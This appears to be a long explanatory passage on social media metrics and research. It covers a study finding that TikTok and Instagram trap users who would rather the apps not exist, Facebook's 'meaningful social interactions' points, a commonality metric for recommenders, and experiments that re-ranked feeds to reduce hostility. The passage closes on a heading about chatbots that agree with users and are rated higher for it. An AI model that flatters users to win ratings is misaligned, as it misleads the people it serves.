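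The fall from $55 to $39 is expected, since TikTok is less useful when fewer friends are on it. Other students leave TikTok in both the $39 and −$24 cases, so the change between them comes from what the student is comparing. For the $39 price, she compares having TikTok with not having it after others on campus have already left the app, while for the −$24 price she compares the campus as it is now with one where nobody has the app.

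Let $u(1,X)$ be the value of using TikTok when a share $X$ of other students use it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of being without it while they do. Set the value of a campus where nobody uses it, $u(0,0)$, at zero. Then

$$\text{price for quitting alone} = u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

$$\text{price for switching it off} = u(1,X) - u(0,0) = u(1,X)$$

If the average figures belonged to a single student, $u(1,X)$ would be −$24 and $u(0,X)$ would be −$24 − $55 = −$79. She would be $24 worse off using TikTok than if it did not exist, but $79 worse off if she were the only one without it. It would therefore be sensible for her to stay unless she were paid $55 to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can occur without weak will or a mistake on her part, although either could make it worse.

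A pact to quit might not hold. Even if others on campus had quit TikTok, the average student would still want $39 to stay off it, so students would have a reason to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy being among the few with access to the latest trends. If everyone went back, the average student would again be $24 worse off than if everyone had stayed off.

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. Fear of missing out came up in 76% of answers about Instagram and 40% of those about TikTok. A third of the TikTok answers mentioned addiction, so impulse probably keeps some users there too.

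A company can profit from the trap by making life worse for people who do not use its product. Suppose TikTok changed its links so that people without an account could no longer watch videos friends sent them, and this made being without the app $10 worse, at −$89. The payment users would need to quit alone would rise from $55 to $65, and fewer people would probably quit. Judged by willingness to accept or retention, the product would seem to have improved, though no user would be better off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) argues that this strengthens the case for taxing or restricting social media, and above all for regulating features that make things worse for non-users.

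### Adding up the gains and losses

Non-users named prices too. On average, they would pay $65 to have TikTok switched off for the students who used it, and $39 for Instagram. The final TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, which gives two very different totals for four weeks:

| | One user at a time | Compared with a campus without TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| 371 users | 371 × $55 = $20,405 | 371 × −$24 = −$8,904 |
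| 336 non-users | $0 | 336 × −$65 = −$21,840 |
| Total | $20,405 | −$30,744 |
| Per student | $29 | −$43 |

The usual calculation has two errors. It measures each user's gain against being the only one left out, so the worse it is to be left out, the more valuable TikTok appears. It also counts the effect on non-users as zero, although they account for 71% of the loss in this sample.

Non-users are over-represented in the sample because many TikTok users declined to take part. Among the students who began the survey, 66% had used TikTok in the past month. If the sample had the same share of users, the average loss would be about $38 per student instead of $43.

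A bigger problem is that only 57% of TikTok users agreed to join, and those who declined may like the app more. If they valued its existence at about $32 on average, the average for all TikTok users would be zero. They would have to value it at about $110 on average to bring the total for users and non-users to zero. The negative total is therefore fairly robust if the non-users' answers can be trusted, but the negative average among users is less robust.

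The evidence for Instagram is weaker still. Only 46% of users agreed to take part, and if the rest valued the app's existence at just $5, the average would be zero. Even among participants, the median user valued Instagram's existence at $10. The final sample also included only 25 non-users. Some of the students who declined were worried about privacy and not especially fond of the app, but fewer of those who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram (39%, compared with 57% of participants).

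### Objections to the prices

Students could name a price as low as −$200 for switching TikTok off, meaning they would pay $200 for it to happen. They could not go below zero for quitting alone, since anyone can leave TikTok for nothing. To test whether this difference produced the result, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that everyone who had asked for no payment to quit alone would have paid $210 to do so. The average price for quitting alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the unequal scales do not explain the change of sign.

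People may also like the idea of everyone putting down their phones, whatever the app. The researchers therefore put the same questions to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, who wanted money both to quit alone and to have the apps switched off for everyone. So the method does not automatically give a negative answer. But these users also asked for clearly less money to have the apps switched off for everyone than to quit alone, although few people fear missing out on Google Maps. Some of the gap for social media may likewise come from a dislike of large technology companies or of other people's phone use.

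The choices involved real money only in a limited sense. The researchers said they would carry out a mass switch-off if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. They never recruited enough to do so, and they concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching the threshold at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not give less negative answers. Still, each student had only a tiny chance that their choice would be the one that counted.

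In response to a purely hypothetical question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. When asked about switching it off on campus for four weeks without payment, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to do so. Many TikTok users apparently want a break that their friends share, but don't want the app to disappear for good. It would be a mistake to multiply −$24 by the number of months in a year, or by the number of TikTok users in the world.

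The trap also doesn't fit the deactivation experiments neatly. People who were paid to leave Facebook left while nearly all their friends stayed. In the model, this is the worst position for the average TikTok user, at −$79, yet the people who left Facebook felt slightly better than those who stayed. College students on TikTok may differ from adults on Facebook, and a mood questionnaire may not capture the effect of missing a social event. Students may also overestimate how bad it would be to be left out.

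Bursztyn and colleagues accept that the fear of missing out may be mistaken. They asked TikTok users who would prefer a world without the app how they would feel if they were the only one to quit. Of these users, 35% mentioned missing out, 33% expected not to mind and 17% expected to benefit. If the fear is mostly mistaken, people could learn that they can leave by trying a month off the app on their own, but if it is justified, they need others to leave with them.

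The best evidence on whole campuses comes from Facebook's early years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, as described by Allcott and colleagues, used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. This is about 40% larger than the improvement when people left Facebook individually in 2020, as one would expect if other people's use causes part of the harm. However, Facebook had no news feed then and less than a hundredth of its later users. A better test would switch an app off at randomly chosen colleges and survey all the students there, including those who had never used it.

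## Two metrics meant to capture community

The prices that students put on TikTok depended on what other students were doing, which a score based on one user's clicks or ratings cannot reflect. One remedy is to include relations between people in the metric. Facebook tried this in 2018, when it began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a points system for comments, reactions and shares. Computer scientists and media scholars later proposed "commonality", which measures how far a recommender makes all its users familiar with the same kinds of film, music or books.

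### How Facebook scored a conversation

Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), promising more posts from friends and family and more posts that start discussions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for wellbeing than passively watching videos. The company also had a commercial motive, as Hagey and Horwitz reported from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

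Staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give a comment relative to a like. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting that feedback. The weights therefore reflected both the survey answers and the predicted increase in posting.

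In the early 2018 version, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment with at least five different words earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented counts and an assumed multiplier of 1 for friends.

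| | A friend's news that her mother is home from hospital | A news page's story about a school banning headscarves |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1) | 60 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Emoji reactions (5) | 12 "love" → 60 | 40 "angry" → 200 |
| Reshares without text (5) | 0 | 10 → 50 |
| Comments of five words or more (30) | 5 → 150 | 30 → 900 |
| Total | 270 | 1,170 |
| Multiplier | 1 (friends) | 0.3 (strangers) |
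| Score | **270** | **351** |

Facebook's feed ranked posts by predicted interactions, much as X does, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula removes 70% of the story's points because the people arguing are strangers, yet the story still wins. With 20 comments instead of 30, it would have scored 261 and lost, so the discount had some effect, but a long enough argument could overcome it.

The company's own survey had supported a different formula. People said that who interacted with them mattered more than how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared, because a reshare is mostly an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The multipliers reflected the finding about who interacted, but a reshare was still worth at least five likes.

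### Time spent, and what the researchers found about anger

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Later that month, Facebook (2018) reported that it had already reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was about 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), or about two minutes per daily user. But the fall came in the last quarter of 2017, before MSI launched, and the only specific change the company mentioned was showing fewer viral videos.

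The evidence on MSI's effect is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note reporting that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook. The two accounts agree that more people used Facebook each day.

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had become worse. According to one internal memo, however, users considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. This suggests that favouring friends and family was sound and that the problem came from awarding points for comments and reshares.

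The best-documented problem was with the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company reduced the value of an angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018, then to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were as active as before, so giving weight to angry reactions had apparently not increased activity.

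Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry clicks would have made up less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But they clustered on certain posts, where they could still have a large effect that a platform-wide average would hide.

Removing the angry points would not change the order in the example. The headscarf story would fall from 351 to 291 points but stay ahead of the friend's news, because most of its points come from comments.

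### Why comments failed as a proxy for ties

A proxy is a measure used in place of something that is hard to observe. Comments may have been a reasonable proxy for ties between people as long as little depended on them. Suppose that, of 1,000 posts, 950 are by friends and have 4 comments each, and 50 are political and have 40 comments each. About two-thirds of the comments are on friends' posts, so an analyst who sampled comments at random would mostly find friends talking. But if Facebook ranked the posts by number of comments, all 50 political posts would come first, and the proxy would fail even if nobody changed how they write or comment.

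But publishers and politicians did change what they wrote. One Polish party told Facebook that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that a post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Others gamed the score with less effort. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop was worth 15 likes, according to Merrill and Oremus.

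The points also affected which fixes Facebook would accept. Its staff had found that the algorithm boosted posts when it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share them. Reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and in 2020 a team proposed reducing it more widely. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a means to wellbeing, but it now turned down changes that lowered MSI.

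Even an accurate count would have missed much of what people do for their friends. If someone reads that her friend's mother is home from hospital and drives over with dinner, her visit earns the post no points. The word "friend" was also losing some of its meaning. In an internal presentation from May 2018 that Gizmodo published, a Facebook employee argued that ranking removes almost all the downside of adding friends, because the feed will hide their dull posts. As a result, the employee argued, a friend request comes to mean only that the other person might one day post something interesting. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

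Facebook had a more direct way to study ties. Merrill and Oremus describe experiments in which the company showed some people more often in the feeds of randomly chosen friends, then checked whether the pairs kept in touch after the experiment ended. Contact on Facebook is only part of a friendship, but unlike a count of comments under a post, such an experiment can show whether a ranking change brings two people closer.

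### Facebook's reply

Facebook's fullest defence is *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a staff memo from autumn 2021. It points out that polarisation in America began rising decades before social media, and that it has fallen in some countries with high social media use. It accepts that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle", but argues that ranking on one platform cannot explain a whole society's divisions. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accuses the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argues that a company can have good reasons to reject a fix its researchers suggest.

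The 2020 deactivation experiment gives the company some support on polarisation, since five extra weeks away from Facebook barely changed how people felt about the other party. The leaked evidence also has weaknesses, because parties that run negative campaigns have an interest in blaming an algorithm and BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook traffic.

Outside researchers have only partly filled the gap. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that the 2018 update changed the make-up of people's feeds more than the other two large updates studied. The update removed from feeds many non-political, low-reaction posts by Pages, the accounts of businesses and publishers. Political posts probably stayed because they provoke discussion. This could make a feed more political even if nobody posted anything angrier than before. *Analyzing News Engagement on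 Facebook* (2024) concludes that researchers would need more detailed data to work out what the individual weights did.

Even if Facebook did not divide America, it could still have chosen a bad measure of friendship. The company largely conceded that the measure was flawed when it stopped counting angry reactions and one-character comments and, in 2021, began to give less weight to whether people were likely to comment on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

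### A metric drawn from public service media

Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, took their evaluation target from public service media, organisations such as the BBC and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation that answer to the public, often receive public money and are meant to be independent of the government. Their long-standing aims besides audience size include universality, which involves giving the whole population some experiences in common, and diversity, which involves making room for minority cultures.

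Ferraro and colleagues combine the two aims in the idea of cultural citizenship, under which full membership of a society includes seeing one's own culture represented with dignity and getting to know other people's. They cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. If Hall is right, a black viewer can benefit from what her white neighbours watch, and surveys of her own satisfaction with the service would not measure that benefit.

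The metric starts with categories chosen by editors, such as West African films. For each user $u$ and category $g$ it estimates familiarity, $F_{u,g}$, and then multiplies the familiarity of all users together:

$$F_{u,g} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1} R(\pi_u,k,g), \qquad C_g = \prod_{u} F_{u,g}$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the user's list of $n$ recommendations, and $R(\pi_u,k,g)$ is the share of the category's items that appear in the first $k$ places. The patience parameter $\gamma$ is the chance that the user goes on to the next item. At 0.9, she has about a 39% chance of reaching the tenth. Familiarity is therefore the share of the category she can expect to see before she stops. Ferraro and colleagues treat it as the probability that she becomes familiar with the category, so commonality, $C_g$, is the probability that every user does.

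Suppose a small film service has three viewers and two categories, West African films and independent films, with four films in each. Every viewer looks at exactly six recommendations. A personalised recommender gives each viewer more of what they already like. An alternative gives everyone two films from each category and two personal choices.

| | Personalised: West African | Personalised: independent | Alternative: West African | Alternative: independent |
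|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Bruno | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Carol | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average familiarity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Commonality | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Suppose each viewer would enjoy five of the six personalised films but only four of the six in the alternative. Average relevance is 83% for the personalised service and 67% for the alternative, so a standard evaluation would rank the personalised service higher. Average familiarity is the same for both. Commonality is twice as high for the alternative, because when familiarity scores are multiplied, Amina's thorough knowledge of West African film does not make up for Bruno's and Carol's slight knowledge of it.

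Multiplication also makes the metric very sensitive to exceptions. If one account on a service with a million users belongs to a child who sees only cartoons, commonality for West African film is zero, whatever the other 999,999 users see. The score does not depend on whether people see the same works. In the alternative service, it would still be 0.125 if Amina and Bruno each saw two West African films but had none in common. Commonality therefore measures shared familiarity with a kind of film, which gives people less to talk about than having seen the same film.

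### Tests on existing recommenders

Ferraro and colleagues calculated commonality for existing recommenders of films, music and books, using public records of what people had rated or listened to. The film data covered 6,040 users and the music data 18,711. For each medium, the researchers ranked the recommenders by commonality and by older metrics, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated.

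| Agreement with commonality (τ) | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of recommended items relevant to the user) | −0.12 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| A measure of fair exposure across categories | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.65 |
| Variety within each user's list | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

For films and books, how well a recommender suited individual tastes was almost uncorrelated with its commonality. For music, the two were moderately and positively correlated, so personal relevance and shared familiarity do not always conflict.

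The figures for variety weaken the case for a new metric. A τ between 0.73 and 0.85 means that variety and commonality rank two recommenders in the same order roughly nine times out of ten, so a company that already measures variety would usually choose the same recommender if it used commonality instead. It could still miss a system that gives most people varied lists and leaves a minority with nothing from the chosen categories, because the majority's high scores can offset the minority's low ones in an average.

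The researchers also tried to raise commonality directly by building each list one item at a time, drawing at random from either the personalised ranking or a ranking of the editors' categories. In the film data, more draws from the editors' ranking raised commonality while relevance fell gradually, so a service could decide how much relevance to give up. These calculations used existing data and did not test whether people would watch the recommended films. The researchers also assumed that all users begin with the same knowledge of each category, which would mean treating a film student from Dakar the same as someone who has never seen an African film.

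### Who chooses the categories

Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to decide which categories belong on the list, choosing West African films, for example, but not, say, Westerns. The editors would be guided by what the paper calls a value community, the people who know and care about a genre or culture and argue about what is good in it. Ferraro and colleagues distrust a purely statistical search for neglected categories because it might turn up rare content that does nothing for cultural citizenship. In their tests, they acted as the editors themselves and chose works by women and non-binary artists, independent productions and works from outside the West.

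The formula would work just as well with other choices. A government could require familiarity with patriotic war films, and a recommender that showed them to everyone would score highly. Public service broadcasters have some protection against this because regulators and the public can hold them to account, although Ferraro and colleagues admit that the broadcasters' independence may be fragile. A private streaming company that adopted the metric would have to create its own protection. Members of a value community may also disagree about who speaks for it, and a label such as "African film" can hide the differences its admirers care about.

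Facebook also made value judgements when it decided that a comment was worth 30 likes, but it did not publish the weights, and the public learned of them through a leak. A published list of categories at least lets people object to its contents.

### Whether shared exposure creates solidarity

Ferraro and colleagues expect shared familiarity with many cultures to strengthen cultural citizenship over time. They acknowledge that they have no later outcome to check their metric against, as designers of personalisation metrics do, so the case for it rests on political and media theory. People who have seen films from each other's cultures may understand each other better, or they may have watched with indifference or irritation. Milli and colleagues found that engagement-ranked tweets left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents, so contact with another group can backfire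 when it comes through the wrong material. Posts that people on both sides approve of, known as bridging content, might do better.

A broadcast audience also knows that other people are watching, and can talk about the programme at work the next day. A viewer who sees a film under "Recommended for you" has no reason to think that it was recommended to her neighbours too. A high score may therefore give people the opportunity to discuss the same film, which some writers would call a collective capability, without making them any more likely to do so. Telling viewers which films were recommended to everyone, or arranging a local screening, might do more for solidarity than raising the score further.

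A company that optimised commonality could also run into the trouble Facebook had with comments. The metric counts films that appear in a list, so the company could raise its score by filling lists with West African films that most people scroll past. Counting only films that people finish would make this harder, but would still not show whether anyone discussed them. Facebook's experiments with pairs of friends suggest a more direct check. A service could recommend the same film to everyone in some randomly chosen towns, then ask people there and elsewhere a few weeks later whether they had talked about a film with someone outside their usual circle.

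## Six months of feeds re-ranked to reduce hostility

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured several later social outcomes, whereas commonality had none to be checked against. In this experiment, Stray and colleagues changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 American presidential election, then surveyed them about their political opponents, their wellbeing and their experiences online. The researchers used a Chrome extension, so the companies were not involved.

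When a participant opened one of the sites, the extension fetched the first few dozen posts, sent their text to the researchers' server and displayed what the server sent back. Adverts and uncaptioned pictures stayed in place. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. The sample was 9,386 people. Between September 2024 and February 2025, two-sevenths of those who enrolled kept the platforms' own ranking, and one-seventh got each of five alternatives.

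### Five ways to change a feed

The organisers chose two of the methods themselves and took three from a competition judged by experts. The organisers' two only reorder posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" scores the language of each item on six qualities, such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and moves high scorers up. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracts points for hostile language:

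$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Here $B$ is the average score for the six good qualities, $P$ covers divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ covers insults, threats and other abuse. Suppose someone posts a moving personal story about losing a job and blames immigrants, and the post scores 0.6 for $B$, 0.6 for $P$ and 0.3 for $T$. A dry, courteous explanation of the job market scores 0.4 for $B$ and zero for $P$ and $T$. The first method ranks the story higher (0.6 against 0.4), and the second ranks the explanation higher (0.4 against 0.15).

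The competition winners bring in posts from outside the user's feed. "Add News" inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings. The stories match topics the user already sees and make up at most 15% of the day's posts. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaces the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. "Diverse Approval" replaces posts about politics and social issues with ones that both Democrats and Republicans should find valuable.

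Diverse Approval is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours content approved by groups that usually disagree. Community Notes, the system on X that adds corrections to posts, uses a similar principle. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post, from 1 to 5. The lower estimate is the bridging score, and a post needs at least 3 to qualify. The scores below are invented.

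| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's jibe at Republicans | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A guide to polling station hours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Volunteers of both parties rebuilding a flooded school | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The jibe and the guide have the same average, but only the guide qualifies. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions, so a poor result for Diverse Approval could mean that the predictions were wrong rather than that bridging fails.

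### Measuring dislike of the other party

Affective polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party's supporters and how they feel about the other party's. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two neighbours can argue about taxes and still like each other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. A voter who gives her own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, about the average in this study. In this study, the researchers combined the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

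Across all five methods, this index fell by 0.027 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.024. One component, the thermometer gap, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but this change alone was not significant at the 5% level. The American gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so Stray and colleagues compare the effect to reversing two and a half years of the trend. The narrowing is less than 4% of the average gap.

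Only about half of the fall in the index reflects warmer feelings towards the other party. Feelings about opponents improved by 0.025 SD and feelings about people's own party cooled by 0.028 SD, and neither change was significant on its own. A Democrat who lowers her rating of Democrats from 75 to 74 narrows the gap between her ratings of the two parties as much as one who raises her rating of Republicans from 35 to 36, but she feels no warmer towards Republicans. Cooler feelings towards one's own party could reflect weaker tribal loyalty or general disgust with politics. Trust in people generally rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100, which makes disgust less likely.

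The index is a proxy for how people treat each other. Political scientists disagree about whether affective polarisation makes people more willing to accept political violence or breaches of democratic rules. The re-ranked feeds had no significant effect on support for violence, empathy with opponents, wellbeing or news knowledge.

The null result for wellbeing is more informative than the one for news knowledge. The survey measured wellbeing with questions such as how often people had felt calm or woken up rested. The estimated effect was −0.003 SD with a margin of error of 0.04, so a gain as large as the 0.06 SD improvement in mood from leaving Facebook is unlikely. News knowledge was measured by asking participants whether five headlines were true, and the margin of error was 0.09 SD. The average effect on knowledge also combined a fall of 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats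 with no significant change among Democrats. The researchers examined many subgroups, which calls for caution, but the difference between these two was almost four times its standard error.

### Better feelings, worse experiences

Stray and colleagues measured experience by asking people whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD.

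The statistical evidence for this fall is stronger than for the improvement in polarisation. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.002 for experience and 0.02 for polarisation. A strict correction for the eight survey outcomes in the main results would require a p-value below about 0.006, which only the experience result meets. This correction may be too strict for polarisation, since four of the five methods were meant to reduce it.

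The table gives survey effects in SD and changes in time in minutes per day. Bold figures are significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
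| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Diverse Approval had the best effect on user-reported experience but the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but the worst effect on experience. User-reported experience therefore cannot serve as a proxy for polarisation, and a fall in polarisation does not mean that users' experience has improved. Reducing polarisation does not always worsen experience, since the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic method reduced it with no significant loss of experience. The study was too small to establish which method reduces polarisation most.

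Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. They also suspect that the new posts displaced ones that users valued, though Add News deleted nothing and could only have pushed other posts further down. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that it had no real cycle of user testing to improve the methods.

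The questions may explain part of the fall. Someone who reads an accurate report about a famine might well say she has seen something bad for the world, even if she is glad to know about it. The combined score does not distinguish her answer from that of someone whose feed was full of insults.

A less hostile feed can also be more enjoyable. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network that allows custom feeds. The researchers made the extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify less prominent, without judging the content of individual posts. Users saw less toxic and political content and enjoyed the platform more than those who got an engagement-based feed. But the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves to imitate commercial ranking, and it may have been less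 polished than the real feeds used for comparison in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

### Time on each platform

In the headline result, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are only seconds, but the extension recorded little use overall. Relative to average daily use in the study, they are roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits the result for X better than the result for Facebook.

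The headline figures are supposed to cover all five methods, but they are also nearly identical to those for the two Uprank methods combined, which suggests an error in the tables. A simple average of the five methods gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The directions are the same as in the headline figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

Some of the new ranking methods increased time spent on X, which suggests that X's own ranking did not already maximise it. X may therefore be able to reduce hostility without people using it less. The team says it does not know why the platforms differed.

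### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

Meta and outside academics had tested other changes to feeds during the 2020 election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. For the treated half, they cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36% for three months. Affective polarisation did not measurably change, though they calculated that the study could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 SD.

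Another experiment in the same project, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), tested a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that this feed did not significantly change affective polarisation either. On Facebook, users saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, so the effects could have offset each other.

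Meta's experiments may have left too much of the hostility in place. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw, but uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or about one fewer view a day. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostile posts directly. Its browser extension used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

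The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and had 1,256 participants. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more to others'. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. The second group saw 23% more and felt 2.5 degrees colder. Engagement did not change significantly in either group.

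People who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when asked in their feed. But when surveyed after the experiment, they did not differ significantly from the control group in how often they recalled feeling various emotions. With only the later survey, researchers would have missed the effect on anger.

Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. They describe it as similar to this result, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from warmth towards opponents, as the standardised scores suggest, the comparable figure is roughly 0.7 degrees. An effect smaller than Piccardi and colleagues found would not be surprising, since they selected X users with political feeds, removed nearly all the hostile posts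 and surveyed people the day after the experiment.

An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain concludes that changing people's ideological exposure often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This fits the results from Meta and from Piccardi and colleagues, but it fits Add News less well, because that method lowered polarisation by adding reliable journalism and did not single out hostile posts.

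### How far the result reaches

Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, only 5,700 answered the one before the election and 3,739 the one in January. The treatment and control groups lost people at nearly the same rate, so dropout probably did not cause the effect. But people who keep an experimental extension for months in return for $5 a survey may be unusually tolerant of a feed that annoys them. Other users might report that their experience worsened more.

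The study lasted six months, but not everyone was exposed for that long. Three of the methods started only in October, and on Facebook they began eight days before the pre-election survey opened. The evidence on longer exposure therefore comes mainly from the January survey, which had the fewest responses.

The extension did not work on phones. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of under ten minutes a day on the three sites. Changing the phone feeds too might well have had a larger effect, although scaling up the measured effect in proportion to the minutes would not be a valid way to estimate how much larger.

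It is unclear whether the result depends on X. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the effect on polarisation was −0.015 SD and not significant. When the researchers excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect was again −0.027 SD. Three of the five methods had no significant effect individually, so the pooled estimate does not show that all five work.

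Stray and colleagues expect a bigger improvement if a platform adopted this kind of ranking for everyone. Less polarised people tend to share less polarising posts, so their friends' feeds would improve too, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write for both sides. The experiment could not test either effect, because participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds and politicians and journalists had no new audience to write for.

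Writers might also learn to tailor their posts to the scoring model, as some did when Facebook rewarded comments. If a platform rewarded compassion and personal stories, a campaign could make the same attack through a touching anecdote. The toxicity penalty would apply to some of these posts, but only if the model detected the attack.

Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would offer prosocial feeds to Bluesky users. This could show whether people keep using such a feed when nobody pays them. But users would choose the feed themselves, so comparing them with other users would not show the feed's effects.

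## Chatbots that agree with users and are rated higher for it

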